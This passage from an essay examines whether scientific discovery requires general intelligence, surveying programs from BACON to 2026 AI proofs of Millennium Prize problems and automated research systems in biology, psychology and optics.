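Langley's program BACON, which he began in the 1970s, put this into practice. Its main rules were simple. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. If the result was constant, it reported a law. The table applies these rules to the planets, using each one's distance from the Sun (D, in multiples of the Earth's distance) and the length of its year (P, in Earth years).

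| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

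Collins objects that BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the law. People had made the observations, separated them from noise and, one might add, decided that distance and period were the quantities to compare. Collins was writing about this dispute by 1989, in *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge*, when philosophers were debating whether programs like BACON refuted the view that all knowledge depends on social factors.

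His objection is correct but narrower than it seems. Kepler also found his third law in distances and periods that he and other astronomers had already worked out, so BACON repeated that step of Kepler's work but none of the earlier ones. This is evidence against the claim that finding a law in good data needs general intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether choosing and cleaning the data does.

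Asimov Press gives a similar example from mathematics. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician combined and varied simple concepts, kept the interesting ones, and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers. Many of its discoveries turned out to be implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. General intelligence does not always prevent people from being misled by their data either. In the nineteenth century the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were higher on low ground, and he blamed bad air that collected there. He had organised his records around the wrong cause, because the low districts were also nearer the polluted Thames.

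Richard Sutton has a more recent version of the view that discovery is search. In a June 2026 speech, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into three steps: producing varied options, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He finds the same process in evolution, planning and the scientific method.

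Sutton thinks that ordinary generative models lack the second step. They may produce a good new idea, but they can't evaluate it, so it is lost. He considers systems capable of true discovery when engineers add a way to test the ideas, and his examples are AlphaGo's 37th move and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Since AlphaGo and AlphaFold are both narrow systems, his view implies that at least some discovery doesn't need general intelligence.

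Most of his examples come with a quick and reliable test, such as winning a game or passing a proof checker. AlphaFold fits his scheme less well, because it learned from protein structures already determined by experiment and does not test its predictions in a laboratory. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how far the approach extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

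In his history of general relativity, Zahavy stresses that Einstein had almost no error in Newton's predictions to guide him. But by 1913 Einstein could evaluate his ideas against a list of requirements, including that the new theory agree with Newton's for weak gravity and slow motion. He and Grossmann tried out equations against the list, much as Sutton describes. They found nearly the right equations but rejected them, because a wrong assumption about static gravitational fields led them to believe that the equations failed the comparison with Newton. This mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks that current systems could in theory find such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

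Sutton's three steps therefore describe the search for the equations quite well, but they describe less well how Einstein decided what a theory of gravity should achieve. That earlier stage could also be described as varying and testing ideas, but nobody has specified the options or the test precisely enough to program. Sutton and Zahavy mostly disagree about whether this stage is more search of the same kind.

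*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that Zahavy believes mathematics needs such a jump too, although the material there is abstract rather than physical. The proofs AI systems produced in 2026 are therefore relevant to his claim only where they introduce new concepts or assumptions rather than just derive results from old ones.

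### Two proposed tests

In 2021 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build, by 2050, an AI system that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with a high degree of autonomy. The "Turing" part is a test of whether anyone could distinguish the system's work from that of the best human scientists.

Kitano's challenge has the advantage of covering the whole chain, including acceptance, but that may also make it very slow to score, as Shechtman's 29 years suggest. The judges would also need detailed records to determine whether people had chosen the question or rescued a failing experiment. The comparison with human scientists could mislead, because a machine might do excellent science in an obviously inhuman way. Even if a machine won, researchers would still have to find out what else it could do before deciding whether science needs general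 intelligence.

The other test comes from Zahavy's question of whether an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could invent general relativity. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1907, when Einstein had the idea of the falling observer, and see how far it gets. If they published the collection of texts, anyone could search it to check whether a result was really new. This would address a problem raised in *The Refutability Gap*, where the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that claims about machines deriving new science are hard to refute, partly because outsiders cannot search the training data.

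The test would need careful preparation:

- A modern preface or editor's note in a scanned book could give the answer away, so the researchers would have to check dates page by page.
- Far less text survives from before 1907 than current models train on. A failure might mean only that the model had too little to read, so it should first show that it can solve ordinary physics problems of the period.
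- The wording of the task decides which part of discovery it tests. A model that receives Einstein's full list of requirements only has to find the equations, which Zahavy already thinks possible. One that receives the request "improve the theory of gravity" has to find the requirements as well.
- The model must choose its best theory before anyone marks it. If it writes ten thousand theories and an examiner who knows the answer picks out Einstein's, the examiner has done the evaluation.

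A single success would refute Zahavy's claim that language models cannot make the jump, provided the researchers could rule out leaks and lucky guesses. It would not yet refute the claim that discovery needs general intelligence, because a model trained on everything in print before 1907 would know about law, cooking and theology as well as physics. The researchers could therefore train a second model on only the physics and mathematics, with the same computing power. If that model also found the theory and could do little else, a narrow system would have made one of the most admired discoveries in science. If only the broad model succeeded, and did so repeatedly on other discoveries too, that would be the first direct evidence for the breadth argument.

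## AI results in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven unsolved problems. Alain Connes, one of the four advisers who chose them, reportedly said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". By late November 2026, AI systems had produced apparent solutions to two of the seven and to half of a third problem, though the institute had not formally accepted any of them.

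Connes's remark is second-hand. The Week's *Proof* takes it from a Wall Street Journal article that Ben Cohen wrote 26 years later. Lichfield (2000), in *$7m reward to solve maths puzzles*, quotes Connes comparing such problems to an unclimbed Mount Everest, with no mention of computers. Connes did hope that the prizes would correct the "wrong idea" that computers would overtake mathematics, so the remark is consistent with his views, but its exact wording and context are uncertain.

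As quoted, Connes's remark is a claim of impossibility, like Lucas's, rather than an AI-completeness claim, because he did not say that a generally intelligent machine could solve the problems. He may have meant only that calculation could not settle them. That would be a reasonable point about one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about infinitely many numbers. Computers had checked the first 1.5 billion of them by 2000 and trillions by 2021, but no amount of checking could have proved the hypothesis.

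Others had been far too optimistic. According to Boston Review, Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that computers would reach four milestones within ten years, including discovering and proving an important new theorem.

### Proofs a computer can check

Mathematics suits machines because a computer can check a finished proof. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier steps, known theorems or a few basic axioms. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even, a proof has to supply a whole number that gives 2m + 2n when doubled. Lean accepts m + n. If a language model supplies m × n, Lean rejects the proof and displays the equation it could not confirm.

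A model can use this response to improve its next attempt:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean.
2. The model proposes a proof, or breaks the theorem into smaller statements and tries to prove those.
3. Lean checks the proposal and reports any step that fails.
4. The model revises the proposal and submits it again.

The loop supplies the evaluation that Sutton thinks generative models lack. It also lets many contributors work on the same proof. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, a map of all the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could pick one statement and prove it. A group of AI agents could divide up a proof in the same way.

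Lean can't verify that a theorem is the one its author meant to state. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing any number by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement may be true for a trivial reason. A failed check also doesn't show how close an argument came to working. Another difficulty, according to Live Science, is that the variety of problems in mathematics is unlimited, whereas chess and Go are finite.

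### From olympiads to open problems

DeepMind's AlphaProof was built around this loop. A language model first translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, using a search like AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for a set of three. Nature published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

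AlphaProof was a narrow system, since it could only produce proofs in Lean. By July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind had outperformed it. Each solved five of that year's six olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit, which showed that specialised training on a proof checker was not the only way to reach this level.

The research group Epoch AI runs a later, harder benchmark called FrontierMath, whose top tier, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores,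 but they can't account for most of the rise.

The open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test of discovery than FrontierMath's problems, whose writers already know the answers. Lean FRO reports that one Erdős problem was resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that people told a language model what they wanted and it wrote the code. In May 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had solved a more famous one, the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the answer is five, found by joining two equilateral triangles along a side, but the general question is very hard. According to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*, outside mathematicians verified the proof, which applied algebraic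 number theory to this geometry problem.

In June 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that AI systems were "doing things that humans know how to do already". That claim became hard to maintain in July, at least for results, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

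### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they can be written

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

together with the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures viscosity, which smooths the motion out, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the moving fluid carries its own momentum along, and it can make small swirls stronger. Clay's question is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Clay's official statement of the problem accepts a proof of either answer, and it allows a smooth outside force in a proof of blowup.

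On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a blowup can happen. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, spinning ever faster as it narrows. One can see the difficulty by rearranging the equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Any flow satisfies the equation if one defines the force as whatever is left over on the right-hand side. But when the speed blows up, the terms on the right become enormous, and the force usually does too, in which case the blowup proves nothing. The proof needs a flow whose enormous terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

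OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found one:

1. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's problems. They set groups of agents, all running on a new internal model, to work on every open one. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Staff also gave the agents some easier problems. About 100 agents took some 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.
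3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and showed them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
5. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

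By this account, the Lean check came after the discovery. The agents may also have checked parts of their work in Lean during the search, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did, or how they told promising arguments from bad ones. A formal verifier may therefore have mattered less to the search than it did for AlphaProof.

Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. Willison calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

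According to The Week, Sophia Chen called this approach "brute force" in Wired. The term fits the scale of the effort, but the method was unlike Deep Blue's. Nobody can list every possible idea for a proof the way a chess program can list every legal move, so the agents had to choose which ideas to pursue.

### Who deserves credit for the blowup

The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had been working with AI on related equations and had found a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method, but that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof.

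Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI also cited an internal investigation, which found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, but outsiders can't check this finding.

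Both teams relied on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach, known as forcing, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it, according to Scientific American. Even if OpenAI saw none of the pair's work, its staff learned from the rumour that such problems might now be within reach, which is useful when choosing what to attempt.

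On 11 September Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has certified a proof that the paper doesn't explain, and the proof in the paper still needs human checking.

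OpenAI's result left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. They had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim.

### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Solving Clay's problem requires a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be defined exactly and without contradiction, and a proof that it has a "mass gap", which implies that it predicts no massless particles.

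On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint, the physicists had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published that version but not the original proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Their judgement therefore rests mostly on Lean and on their reading of the formal statement.

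The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone". He also thought that ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the proof needed a great deal of skilled labour, which machines can now supply, rather than a new idea. Witten sees nothing comparable to build on for the mass gap, which he guesses is still far off.

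OpenAI announced two other results the same day and published the output for both. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, from three dimensions to any number of dimensions. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds roughly that no algorithm can solve satisfiability much faster than exponential search. A disproof would not show that P equals NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial. Mathematicians were still working out what these results mean.

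### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have two parts and can be pictured as points on a plane. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function is zero lies on a single line, where the first part is ½. The positions of these points determine how far the number of primes below a given limit differs from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

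On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they began serious work on 6 October and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods. Alpöge says that he steered the research but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and supplied important ideas for combining the methods. He admits that some of these ideas are outside his field and that he doesn't fully understand them.

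He released a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, certified the proof a day later. Specialists had checked three things:

- The statement is the right one. It matches the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, the shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that formal statement the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
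- The proof doesn't assume what it sets out to prove. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The checker is not at fault. Several independent programs also accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. Two of the programs come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one.

The certified result also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and deal with primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11 and 19. It does not cover every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

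### Proofs that nobody has read

Reading the Riemann proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than sixteen years. Mathematicians disagree about how valuable such a proof is.

The case for accepting a computer-checked proof is strong if the only question is whether the theorem is true. Human referees get tired and miss gaps, while Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the computer is "way pickier than I am". There is also a precedent. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and most mathematicians eventually accepted it.

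But Appel and Haken understood why those cases were enough, and nobody yet understands the whole Riemann proof. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Lacking the "why" is a practical loss as well as an aesthetic one, because mathematicians often learn more from the ideas in a proof than from the theorem. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten thinks a correct proof could be a kind of Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics, if people understand it.

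The gap may close, as Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods and Alpöge wants to write a readable version. The models might also do much of this work. Until someone does it, Buzzard's complaint that AI companies are doing only one part of the job is fair.

The dispute is about what counts as "solved". Anyone who said that machines could never prove the Riemann hypothesis was almost certainly wrong, but a claim that they could not advance human understanding of the primes would not have been refuted so far. Collins considers acceptance by experts part of a discovery, and here it took only a day because Lean had reduced most of the question to one that computers could answer.

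### What people supplied

Machines did most of the proving, but people contributed to each of the three results on Clay's list.

| | Navier–Stokes, with a force | Yang–Mills existence | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier techniques | Forcing, from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Balaban's work of the 1980s | Several existing methods |
| Steering | Staff moved agents and passed ideas between groups | Not disclosed | Alpöge chose directions |
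| Main argument | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI's model | Largely Claude, by Alpöge's account |
| Formal statement | Author not disclosed | Author not disclosed, checked by physicists | Loeffler and Stoll |
| Explanation for readers | A paper that doesn't match the Lean code | 1,147 pages, unpublished | Four-page note |

Mathematicians also supplied the problems. They had spent decades deciding that these questions mattered and stating them precisely, so the AI systems did not have to choose a goal the way Einstein did when he decided what a theory of gravity should achieve. None of the results is known to rest on new basic assumptions of the kind Zahavy has in mind, though the unread proofs may contain new concepts.

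Relying on earlier techniques doesn't make the machines' contribution small. Human mathematicians do the same, and Balaban's methods had been in print for decades without anyone completing the proof. The contribution of human guidance is harder to assess. OpenAI's staff moved their agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and judging which problem has become promising is an important part of research. The decision was fairly obvious by then, and a program might have made it too, but nobody has reported a run without such help.

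Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not how it was found. Information about the division of labour between humans and AI comes mainly from OpenAI and an Anthropic employee, and both companies benefit if their models look capable. Their accounts may well be accurate, but checking them independently would require the prompts and the full record of the agents' work.

### Narrow or general systems

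OpenAI called the model that solved the unit distance problem general-purpose. It describes the Navier–Stokes model only as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, with unprecedented results on benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests that the model has abilities outside mathematics. OpenAI has not disclosed what data it trained this model on, how much of the training was mathematical, or how the model performs at unrelated tasks. Mint described the model used for the Yang–Mills proof only as unreleased. Claude is a general language model, but Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version he used, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had given it extra training in mathematics.

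All three results most likely came from systems that are general in the loose sense. If so, they don't refute the claim that research mathematics needs general intelligence in that sense. They probably do refute it under a strict definition of AGI, since a system can prove theorems about fluids and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation or count stacked blocks.

Narrow systems had also been looking for blowups. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* describes a search that found a likely blowup in the Euler equations using AI that had little in common with language models. The researchers expected that proving it might take years. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University works with neural networks that train on the equations themselves, adjusting a candidate flow until it nearly satisfies them. Brown University (2026) reported on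 26 August that if this technique found a candidate for Navier–Stokes, proving it correct could also take years. OpenAI announced its proof thirteen days later.

The comparison doesn't show that narrow systems can't do such work, because these networks were built to find candidates, not to prove theorems, and nobody ran them on anything like the computing power of 10,000 agents. A fairer comparison would use a model as large as OpenAI's but trained only on mathematics. The results so far give some reason to think such a model could succeed. The unit distance proof applied number theory to geometry, and Claude drew on fields that Alpöge did not know. Breadth clearly helped, but as far as anyone has reported, it was breadth within mathematics. A maths-only model could have that breadth without being able to plan a journey or translate a letter.

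## AI results in the empirical sciences

Lean can check a proof in minutes, but confirming that a new material conducts well or that a drug is safe requires an experiment, which may take months and may fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. AI systems have still produced results in biology, psychology and optics. Some carried out only one part of a discovery, while others went from a hypothesis through a test to a conclusion.

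### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

AlphaFold first looks up related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. For instance, when a mutation reverses the electric charge at one position, a matching change at its neighbour can restore the attraction between them. The network repeatedly uses a table of the related sequences and a table of every pair of positions to correct each other, then converts the result into coordinates for the atoms. It learned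 to do this from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured and deposited in a public archive. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest held every two years to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared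 half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

AlphaFold is a narrow system that did one step of the research, predicting the shapes of proteins. People had chosen the problem decades earlier and devised CASP, the contest that tested the predictions. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. People also have to decide which proteins matter and what a shape means. During CASP14, a group in Tübingen used AlphaFold's prediction to interpret X-ray measurements that had puzzled them for ten years, but they still needed the measurements.

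Nobody seems to have claimed that predicting a protein's shape needed general intelligence. Biologists had regarded it as a calculation since at least the early 1970s, when Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence determines the shape. The nearest thing to such a claim was the hope behind Foldit, a 2008 computer game, that people's feel for shapes would help where programs got stuck. In 2011 its players worked out the structure of a viral enzyme, which specialists had failed to do for years. But the hope that people could help did not imply that a machine would need all their other abilities.

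AlphaFold therefore doesn't belong in a count of failed AI-completeness claims, any more than the poker programs do. It is more useful as evidence that a step can be very important to science without needing general intelligence, because a narrow system did something that the Nobel committee thought worth a prize.

### General models with an outside test

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses general language models, but only to make suggestions. It works as follows:

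1. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores the first.
2. Versions of Google's Gemini model propose changes to the program.
3. The evaluator runs each changed version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions, along with some unusual ones, and gives them to Gemini as starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and treating a 4-by-4 matrix as four 2-by-2 blocks then gives 7 × 7 = 49. A programmer can divide a larger matrix into blocks and save multiplications at every level. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six such levels,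 and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

A narrow system had already come close in 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gemini's breadth makes AlphaEvolve easier to apply to new problems, since Gemini can edit almost any program, but a person must still write an evaluator for each problem.

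In biology, checking an AI's work may require a laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Narrow models can already propose such proteins, but an expert usually spends days or weeks operating them. Anthropic gave the expert's job to Claude, which decided where on each target to attach a binder, ran several of the specialist models and chose which designs to submit. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27 per cent) bound to their targets. Anthropic gives the usual rate as 10 to 15 per cent. Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets, but none of its 90 designs worked for the other, a bacterial protein that is hard to bind.

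This arrangement looks much like Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model coordinates them instead of a person. People still selected the targets, most of which protein designers had studied extensively. They also wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens and provided thousands of hours of computing time. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it has released the prompts and the laboratory data.

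In a second test, Claude analysed a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical compound. It first reported that all four peaks it was tracking had disappeared from a spectrum, then checked its work and found that only two had. Agents seldom do this, according to the analysis that Bisht and colleagues cite, and a company has an incentive to publicise a case where one did.

### Whole projects on a computer

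Other developers have tried to automate research from the idea to the finished report. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divided the work into six stages and compared more than 50 systems. Most did well at only two or three stages.

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, covers most of the work that needs no laboratory. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks that search the literature or analyze the data, then adds the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports. An average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, according to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025).

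Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4 per cent of them accurate. They could reproduce 85.5 per cent of the statements about data and confirm 82.1 per cent of those about the literature. Only 57.9 per cent of the interpretations, which combined data and literature, were accurate. That is a poor result for the kind of statement most likely to contain a discovery, although the figure is rough because the percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations.

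Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a run of 20 cycles did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months by allowing a scientist 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Few scientists would have read all 1,500 papers that Kosmos read, so the second estimate probably reflects the amount of activity more than the time saved.

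Of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, three repeat results that people had already reached but Kosmos did not look up. For one of these, Kosmos received measurements from a then unpublished study of how cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It reached the same explanation as the researchers, that the cold brain saves energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out that the brain was making new ones, but the data could not settle this because they recorded the amount of each substance, not how fast the brain was producing it.

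The other four are more original. Two runs added new evidence for known discoveries, and one developed a new method of analysis. Only one, about how neurons age, made what Mitchener and colleagues call a discovery no human researcher had made. In every case, people had already collected the data.

Machine-learning research suits such systems even better, because its experiments are computer programs. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is meant to handle the whole research process, from idea to written paper. Sakana described it in Nature in March 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, one of its papers passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference, which almost a third of the human-written papers failed. The review was for a workshop at the conference, which has lower standards than the main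 programme. Sakana submitted three papers, and only this one scored high enough. The paper was about an idea for improving neural networks that had not worked.

Workshop reviewers see a finished paper and may know little about the exact question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two cases in which the judges were the researchers who had done the original work. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent can write and run all the necessary code and still not answer the question well, which a reviewer who sees only the paper might miss.

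### Running real experiments

AutoCog, short for Automated Cognitive Scientist, carries out experiments on people. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used it to study how people choose between two products that several experts have rated, when some experts are more reliable than others. They supplied the task, limits on the possible experiments and models, and two existing theories. One theory is that people follow the most reliable expert who prefers either product. The other is that they add up all the ratings, giving reliable experts more weight. AutoCog then repeats four steps:

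1. It designs an experiment in which the two current theories predict different choices.
2. It collects choices from participants whom it recruits online.
3. It compares the choices with the predictions and diagnoses what went wrong.
4. It revises or replaces the weaker theory, which it writes as a computer program.

In one run it conducted ten experiments on a total of 250 people. After the first cycle, its best theory typically mispredicted the share of people who would choose a given product by about 30 percentage points. After five cycles, the error was about 10 points.

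One of the final theories was that people raise each expert's reliability to some power before adding up the ratings, and that the power varies from person to person. Suppose an expert with a reliability of 0.9 prefers product A, while two with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 prefer B. With a power of 1, B wins by 1.3 to 0.9. With a power of 5, the most reliable expert outweighs the other two, and A wins by 0.59 to 0.25. A single formula can produce the behaviour that both original theories describe.

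AutoCog also produced a theory that people become less sensitive to ratings as the ratings rise, so that an increase from one to two matters more than an increase from four to five. Jagadish and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and confirmed it with new participants. Psychologists and economists have long believed something similar about money, but the finding may be new for this kind of choice. The evidence for the theory is better than for most AI discoveries, because the prediction could easily have failed.

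In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their system, AHOIS, a more open question. AHOIS controlled a laser, cameras and optical fibres, and they asked it what else this equipment could do. One agent proposed that the speckled light scattered back from an object, which usually spoils the image, might carry enough information to identify the object. A critic agent questioned whether the speckle showed anything except overall brightness. In response, the first agent set three conditions that the measurements had to meet before it would go further.

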